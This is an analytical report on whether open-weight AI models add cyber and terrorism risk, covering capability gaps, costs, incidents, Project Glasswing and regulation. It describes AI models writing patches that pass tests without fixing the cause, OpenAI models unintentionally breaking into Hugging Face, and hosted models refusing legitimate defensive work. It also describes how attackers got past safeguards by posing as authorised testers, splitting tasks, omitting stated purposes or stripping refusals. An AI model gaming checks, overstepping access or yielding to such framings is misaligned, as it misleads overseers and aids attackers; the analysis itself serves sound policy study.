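Open-weight models are also usually cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so these are estimates of what a customer would pay, not what AISI paid.

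An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repeated runs don't help with a step the model can't do.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's $42 per attack covers only successful attempts. If failures cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 for each success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failures may well cost more, since a stuck model can keep going until it reaches the 200-million-token limit. Even so, these sums are far below the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated as the minimum cost of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. An attacker therefore has no financial reason to attack the hosted model's safeguards for a task that both models can do.

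The models also differ in which requests they refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a comparison by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capabilities. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. An attacker without a jailbreak would therefore have got more help from GLM-5.2, even though it was less capable.

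GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which stated no criminal purpose. An attacker could get past the model's refusals by leaving out the reason for the request, without changing the weights.

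### What a better harness adds

Evaluators always test a model inside some harness, and a weak harness can hide what the model can do. O'Connor and Roccia, in *Mythos*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, argue that the harness matters more than the model. Their best evidence is an April 2026 experiment in which researchers put a mid-tier open-weight model into a harness that coordinated several AI agents, and found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. Google confirmed two critical ones that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. Around the same time, Anthropic presented the discovery of such flaws as a reason to restrict Mythos Preview. Vidoc Security Lab's experiments with an open-source harness and commercially available models also support O'Connor and Roccia's view.

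Company tests give a sense of the size of the effect. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes one by Semgrep, which sells tools for finding software flaws. It concerned a common type of website bug that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. The score, called F1, combines the share of reported bugs that are real (precision) with the share of real bugs found (recall):

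F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Semgrep's test, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's system, with a workflow designed for the task, scored 53% to 61%. In a separate test by Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. Both companies had an interest in showing that their software helps, and both comparisons involved differences other than the harness.

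On ExploitGym, a benchmark of turning known bugs into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. O'Connor and Roccia go too far when they say that a bit more engineering would close this gap. They cite no test of the claim and had no access to Mythos, and the same engineering could improve Mythos too. The Chrome experiment shows that an open-weight model can find serious flaws, but not that it can find as many as Mythos Preview or do so as cheaply.

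A good harness can still give attackers a particular ability sooner. If an open-weight model can do a job in a specialised harness but not in the plain one an evaluator uses, the evaluator will record the ability as missing until a stronger model comes out. Attackers don't have to wait for that model, but they need the skill to build the specialised harness unless somebody publishes one.

### Why the estimates differ

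| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Tasks | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of several | General index | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of several | General index | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | 4 |
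| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All subjects together | 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best available | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long attacks on simulated networks | About 4.5 |

The estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch's figures suggest they are, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. The estimates also show no clear trend. AISI measured a narrowing gap between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch's average for the general gap grew from three months to four.

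**Public and private tests.** Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and easy benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's programming ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own test.

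Irregular found a related problem when it hid new vulnerabilities in public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model reconstructed code from memory that contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, which it can't do with code it has never seen. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has also seen hosted models use remembered code, so this inflates scores for both kinds of model, and its effect on the gap is uncertain.

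How far open-weight models trail depends on the skill being tested. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was already level with the best hosted models at finding flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests that skill. On ExploitBench, where models have to build the attack, GLM-5.3 was more than 20 points behind. Long attacks are also difficult because a model that fails one step can't complete the later ones. This may be why GLM-5.2 trailed by more on The Last Ones than on short tasks.

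CAISI and AISI switched off the external safeguards of hosted models in their comparisons. This is the right way to measure what a hosted model could do for a vetted customer or for someone with a perfect jailbreak. Ordinary users get less capability, as SaferAI found with Opus 4.7. The published gaps are therefore an upper limit on the capability that hardening could keep from attackers, and weak safeguards keep less from them.

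Evaluators often know less than a model's developer about how to get the best performance from it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a special prompt from its developer, Z.ai, and the model's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the open-weight models it tested in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers can spend months adjusting a model and its harness for one purpose, so the gap may be shorter for them than AISI measured.

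**Unreleased models.** Companies finish models before they announce them, and some never go on sale. In a summary of Epoch's May results, Tech Jack Solutions says the real lag may exceed four months because the comparison leaves out the best hosted models. The omission matters more for predicting which abilities will spread next than for hardening, since a model that nobody outside the company can use needs protection from theft but not from jailbreaks. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, including the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro from before Moonshot removed security data.

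The gap depends on the attacker's hardware. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer with a good graphics card took up to a year to match the best hosted models. An attacker who wants to run everything at home, so that no provider has records of it, may therefore have to wait longer for the same capabilities than one who rents processors to run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What simulated networks leave out

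No human defenders watched the networks in AISI's tests, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A real security team might notice a strange login at step 5 of an attack and disconnect the machine. The Last Ones also lacked defensive software, and the attacker started inside the network. The Doing Life ranges addressed some of these weaknesses but still contained a deliberate route to the target, which many real networks may not have. All three newer ranges ran on local machines, while many companies keep much of their data with cloud providers.

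These omissions raise every model's results, but their effect on the gap between hosted and open-weight models is less clear, because both were tested under the same easy conditions. If open-weight models make more mistakes and set off more alarms, adding defenders would widen the gap. No published comparison tests this.

The ranges also leave out the attacker's own contribution. AISI tests whether a model can carry out an attack with no human help, so a model that gets stuck after step 11 fails, even though a skilled criminal could do step 12 by hand and let the model continue. Attackers can also pick the most weakly defended of thousands of networks, whereas a model in a test has to attack the network it is given.

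Some tests use real software instead of simulated networks. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. It reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim only had to click once. A criminal could use such an attack without a model that can plan a whole intrusion, as long as the attack was ready before people updated their browsers.

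## Evidence of misuse in the world

If the substitution argument is right, attackers should move from hosted models to open-weight ones as soon as the open-weight models are capable enough. The public record from 2025 and 2026 only partly fits this prediction. Some attackers have used open-weight models, but others kept using hosted models whose owners could catch them, and at least one group of tools used both.

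### Incidents sorted by model

The best-documented attacks of 2025 involved hosted models. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security company doing authorised tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless.

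The same month, Google reported that hackers from Russian military intelligence had attacked Ukraine with malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write its commands. The malware accessed Qwen online through Hugging Face, so a provider was running the model and could in principle have cut the hackers off.

Much of the attention in 2026 went to ARTEX, an open-source harness for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX directs several AI agents through an intrusion with little human help. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it to speed up work they already did, such as surveying networks and attacking passwords.

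One of the six, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in October. It took over the identities of applications made by ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and used them to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of ConnectWise's customers. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group made 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute and reached more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, it gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting the organisation.

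The attackers didn't break into every organisation they reached. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the targeting failed. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, describes the company's own records of the attack as consistent with a person steering scripted tools. IntelFusions doesn't say which model ARTEX was running.

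A separate investigation shows much more clearly which models an attacker chose. IntelFusions relays the findings of Zscaler, a security company that examined the workspace of a Chinese-speaking criminal who had broken into South Korean financial institutions. The prompt histories covered two months, from August to October. The criminal had DeepSeek work on a target first, then told GLM to look for gaps in DeepSeek's work. The workspace also contained projects for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Grok.

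| Incident | Model | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Hosted: Claude | The host |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Hosted: Claude | The host |
| Russian malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Open-weight, run by a provider: Qwen2.5-Coder | Investigators who studied the malware |
| Intrusions at South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | Both: DeepSeek and GLM, beside tools for Claude, OpenAI's models and Grok | Investigators who examined the criminal's files |
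| ConnectWise, 2026 | Unknown | Microsoft and Huntress, from traces of the attack |

The South Korean case counts against the idea that attackers simply switch to open-weight models. By August 2026 this criminal had capable open-weight models and still kept access to hosted tools. The summary doesn't cover how much the hosted models helped, how often they refused, or whether DeepSeek and GLM ran on private machines. Criminals also still buy stolen accounts with model providers, which suggests that free weights don't meet all their needs, though some buyers may just want someone else to pay for the computing.

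### What the record misses

Anthropic could describe the two Claude cases in detail because it had logs of the conversations. Nobody has such logs when an attacker runs a model privately. A victim sees the sign-ins, the malware and the missing data, but these rarely reveal which model helped.

Counts of published incidents can be heavily biased towards hosted models. Suppose 100 criminals use hosted models and another 100 run open-weight models on their own machines. If hosts catch and publicise 20 of the first group, and investigators happen to find two of the second, about 91% of known cases will involve hosted models even though the true share is 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't tell from published incidents alone which kind of model attackers prefer.

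Seized or exposed workspaces are less biased because they contain everything the attacker used, but they come from attackers careless enough to expose them. A better test of substitution would follow the same people before and after a host banned them, and none of these cases does that. A host knows when it closes an account, but not whether the customer then gave up, opened another account or downloaded a model.

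### Terrorism and models without refusals

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, keeps a list of plots and attacks in which AI gave operational help. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals don't separate hosted from open-weight models, and a link to a death doesn't mean the attack would have failed without AI.

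The organisation also published a pilot benchmark that month. It tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright 57% of the time. About a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

Two of the models were public copies of open-weight models that someone had modified to remove their refusals. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. That is a small sample, and compliance doesn't guarantee a correct or useful answer, especially since removing refusals can damage a model in other ways.

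Ordinary models were not a strong barrier either. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A terrorist willing to lie could therefore get a good deal of help without a stripped model. A stripped model is most useful to someone who wants reliable answers or fears that a host will read the conversation. Hosted models were not always safer than open-weight ones. The two safest models were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

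The benchmark measured how models would respond to a terrorist's requests, but it did not examine what terrorists have actually asked models to do. Each question was asked only once, without follow-ups or jailbreaks, so the figures for ordinary models are probably too low.

### Firefox and the patch gap

Epoch AI's October study of Firefox also measured what an attacker could do during the patch gap, the delay between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 exploited all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer.

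The figure of about $1,000 per release covers only the computing for an attack once the set-up was ready. Including preparation and early trials, the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $16,000 per release. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay between the two figures for the first attack and much less for later ones. Neither providers' safeguards nor the model's own refusals stopped the work. Similar attempts on Chrome cost around another $100,000 and failed, though Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or models.

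Before GLM-5.3, few attackers could exploit the patch gap, because doing so took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading hosted model. GLM-5.3 seems to have made this fairly easy. It is not known whether criminals have used the model this way.

In the study, GLM-5.3's fastest success took 12 hours, and the time limit was 48 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If a fix becomes public a full week before users get it, an attacker who needs two days has five days left to use the result. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and move them from test versions to the public faster. Secrecy may help less as models get better at reading finished programs, an ability Anthropic has already demonstrated with Mythos on Windows.

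*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) adds that an exploit is only one step towards harm, because the attacker still has to set up a web page and get people to visit it.

### Black October

In the second half of October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the period "Black October". The worst were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Under certain conditions, the two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

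The people who found how to exploit the PHP flaws used hosted models. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, names GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon as the models behind the work of two security companies, Calif and Wiz. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), Calif began an audit on July 30 and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz reported it on August 24.

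A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the problem in 2024, before AI helped uncover it, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team put off choosing between them. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. A fix became urgent when the reports of August 2026 made the danger concrete.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, relays OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. Defenders then lost some of that lead through leaks. News of the flaws began spreading online on October 20, two days before the fix was due, and the PHP team released it on October 21 instead. Silcock reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the fix came out. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, companies and governments took hundreds of websites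 offline.

Another severe flaw affected GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw was present in 12 years of releases. An attacker soon tried to exploit it on the server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project rebuilt its server and found that upgrading GitLab alone had left it vulnerable.

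None of these accounts ties the attacks to an open-weight model. The attackers may well have used one, since the Firefox study found that models are good at working backwards from a fix to an exploit. They could also have used a hosted model or the leaked technical details. The researchers credited with discovering the flaws had good reason to announce them, while a criminal who found the same flaws with GLM-5.3 would have kept quiet. Black October is therefore good evidence that hosted models can uncover dangerous flaws, but it provides little evidence about open-weight ones.

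Some critics also think the alarm was excessive because, as Silcock describes their argument, models tend to produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic assumptions. This is a real problem in general. Between July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. But the objection is weak for the first PHP flaw, because researchers demonstrated a complete attack on one common type of server with its default settings.

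In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert considers the crypto industry a poor guide to whether new flaws are causing new harm, because it has a long history of hacks.

### The marginal-risk test

A criminal's use of an open-weight model doesn't prove that its release caused the crime. The criminal might have jailbroken a hosted model, used an older download or done the work by hand. The relevant comparison is between what happened and what would have happened without the release, including anything defenders gained from it:

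net added attacks = (extra attacks per month − attacks defenders prevent per month) × months until a similar model arrives anyway

Suppose a release leads to 30 extra successful attacks a month, while defenders use the same model to prevent 10. If another company would have released a similar model four months later, the net effect is (30 − 10) × 4 = 80 additional attacks. If no other company would have released one, the total would keep growing. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. A full calculation would also have to weigh the severity of each attack, since one attack on a power grid could outweigh thousands of stolen passwords.

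The comparison is hard to make for Storm-0940, a group that has stolen data since 2021, often by password spraying (trying likely passwords on many accounts). In October it made more than 151,000 login attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. It got into its victims' systems through the ConnectWise applications, and IntelFusions says it needed no new exploit. AI seems to have made the group faster, so that it could work through far more organisations before anyone could respond. The marginal harm of AI in this case is the additional break-ins that the speed made possible. The marginal harm of releasing any one model could be close to zero if ARTEX would have worked as well with another.

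The Firefox result comes closer to a new ability for ordinary attackers, so the baseline is lower and the potential effect is larger. Even so, the ability adds no harm until someone uses it.

### Lambert's change of emphasis

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has reasoned this way in public and revised his view as evidence came in. In April, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he wrote there that the alarm over open weights was misguided. He noted that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had come and gone. He guessed that running a model of Mythos's size would take around 100 high-end processors and cost about $10,000 a day, which would mean far fewer people could run it than download it. But he thought the danger to computer networks was more tangible than earlier worries, and said it might one day make some releases hard to justify.

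In June, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) argued against government restrictions on open models. By early October, GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month with little public sign of harm, and Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

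Black October came next, and on October 25 Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand listed whether they had been wrong as a topic for their podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. Five days later Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, difficult change in how everybody maintains software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability.

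Lambert still thought others had exaggerated the danger. He quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert found it more reasonable that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had predicted "chaos", and thought that the chaos had so far affected only companies that run large digital products.

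Fasano and colleagues reach a more worrying conclusion about GLM-5.3. They judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they grant that defenders benefit too. Much of the disagreement arises because Fasano and colleagues tested ability, which can rise at once, while Lambert was looking for harm, which takes longer to appear and even longer to trace.

Lambert's early October argument was too confident for that reason. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, victims often discover an intrusion long after it happens, and private use of GLM-5.3 would rarely appear in the record. But widespread failures of hospitals, banks or power supplies would have been obvious whichever model was used, so their absence in those weeks is evidence against the most dramatic predictions.

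Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, accepts much of the substitution argument but still favours wider release. He expects attackers to avoid relying on hosted models, where specialist teams will watch and block them, and to prefer open-weight models they can retrain for hacking. Restricting hosted models would then mostly hold back defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Saxe adds that skilled teams could already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. This is a good point, but it doesn't cover less capable criminals, who may gain the most from a model that does the difficult parts for them.

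### Open-weight models in defence

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the attack as unintentional. It says that other closed models failed to help the defenders because of their guardrails, but an open-weight model did help. The Next Web identifies that model as GLM-5.2.

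GLM-5.2 was useful here because it lacks restrictions, which also makes it useful to attackers. Someone investigating a break-in may have to show a model malicious code and ask how it works, which can closely resemble preparing an attack. When an attack is already under way, a classifier that blocks the investigator's requests doesn't protect anyone.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considered this overstated, telling journalists that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week, so giving both the same model may help the gang first. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could use GLM-5.2 in an emergency, which few hospitals could do.

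The marginal-risk test applies to these benefits too, so an open-weight model helps defenders only to the extent that they couldn't get equal help elsewhere. Some already can. The PHP Foundation, for example, scanned its code with Claude Mythos and used OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports of flaws. Such vetted access suits planned work, where there is time to apply. But an organisation that discovers an intrusion at night and has no special account may find that only a model already on its own machines will answer its questions.

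## What policy responses have achieved

### A head start for defenders

The best-documented programme of vetted access is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected other developers to have models with similar abilities soon, and wanted the owners of important software to find and fix flaws in it first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model.

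Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of that severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. These organisations own their code and pay people to repair it, but most haven't published how many flaws they have fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public figures omit the flaws that companies like Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products.

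Those figures cover a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The models produce "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms try to reproduce the most serious candidates and report the real ones to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic also sends some reports unchecked, sometimes because maintainers ask for them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first public count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

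| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, between these two dates. If the numbers of reported and patched flaws both rose steadily, maintainers had by then patched about 400 of 3,700, leaving almost nine in ten open. Thousands more candidate flaws were still unchecked.

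Critics have cited even lower numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes among 26,153 findings on September 8, which is less than 1%. But most of those findings were unchecked candidates that maintainers had not heard about and so could not have fixed yet. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which gave 217 in November, compared with Anthropic's own total of 629.

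The patch rate is low even by the more generous count. In May, Anthropic explained the low number of patches partly by saying that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public. That period had ended by late August for all 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, 967 would still have been open in November. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without an independent check, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes.

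The main obstacle is a shortage of people. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic scanning tool used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

AI can both find flaws and write patches, but someone still has to check the patches. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on fixing six complex, serious vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

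A patch also protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers before they do, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Before disclosing a flaw, researchers by convention wait up to 90 days for a patch and then about 45 more for users to install it. A flaw patched near the deadline can stay private for about four and a half months, roughly as long as the head start Glasswing gave defenders.

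Some critics doubt that the flaws matter much. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. VulnCheck's figures for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, are stronger evidence. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service, rated six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. The service leaves maintainers to check its reports, so these figures don't apply to reports that security firms have reviewed.

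In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking the claim of 10,000 serious flaws.

Glasswing probably made the partners' own products safer, as the Firefox figures suggest. It did much less for open-source software during the months when Mythos-level hacking was hard to obtain. Anthropic has since said, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access.

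### Protecting the weights from theft

Glasswing's head start also depended on nobody stealing Mythos. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker a company should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attacker the company should withstand | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
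| 1 | An amateur working for a few days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled individual working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group of about ten experts, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A state's routine operation, with about 100 people | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion |

To move up a security level, a company has to reduce the number of people and machines that can access the weights, limit how fast data can leave its network, and eventually defend against tampered hardware. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years and require help from governments.

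Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It intended the protection to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but did not claim that it would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That is close to RAND's third security level. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights, which suggests that it still wanted better protection before creating a model more valuable to thieves.

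Even perfect weight security protects the public only until attackers can download a similar open-weight model. If a thief steals a model that is six months ahead of the best open-weight one, the public loses up to six months of protection.

Developers of open-weight models need this kind of security too, because delaying or withholding a release protects the public only if outsiders can't steal the model's weights. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, and Moonshot trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its security data left in.

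### Action against covert distillation

In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 but defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, praising "legitimate" distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models. He objected to large-scale, secret copying of US companies' technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such copying.

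US suppliers need a licence to sell controlled technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. A listing can make it harder for a company to get processors and software for its next model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025. The listing may have slowed the company or raised its costs, but Z.ai still released GLM-5.3.

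After its July threat, the government issued the joint advisory in September. The advisory recommends ways for hosts to detect and hinder copying but cannot impose penalties. This leaves most of the work to the hosts, which fits the view of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who told Axios that distillation was "definitely a technical issue" when asked whether it was a technical problem or a policy one.

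Sanctions for copying are also a poor tool against misuse, because they depend on how a company obtained its training data, not on what its model can do. They could penalize a company for distilling a harmless model but would not apply to one that developed a dangerous model by itself.

### Rules on releasing weights

In the United States, an executive order of June 2 set up federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The Next Web describes the framework as voluntary and limited to certain closed models, with open-weight models not covered at that stage. The screening therefore applied to models that developers could still fix or withdraw after release, but not to open-weight models, which cannot be recalled.

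Policies that include open-weight models would help only with developers that cooperate, and the most capable open-weight models in 2026 came from China. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that US regulators can't directly control what a Chinese lab releases. CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so some cross-border testing is possible, but CAISI had no power to stop the release.

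**European Union.** The EU's AI Act applies to both open-weight and hosted models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. According to Tse and colleagues, the code says developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk should evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that, because a model is hard to monitor after its weights are public, the code's guidance for open-weight developers emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model.

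The rules have a gap on tampering, because someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing a model's refusals takes too little computing to reach any threshold for significance. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost $1,200, which at $2.50 an hour for a processor would buy about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount at which the act presumes systemic risk. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because it would cover thousands of harmless hobby projects, and a criminal wouldn't register a modified model anyway.

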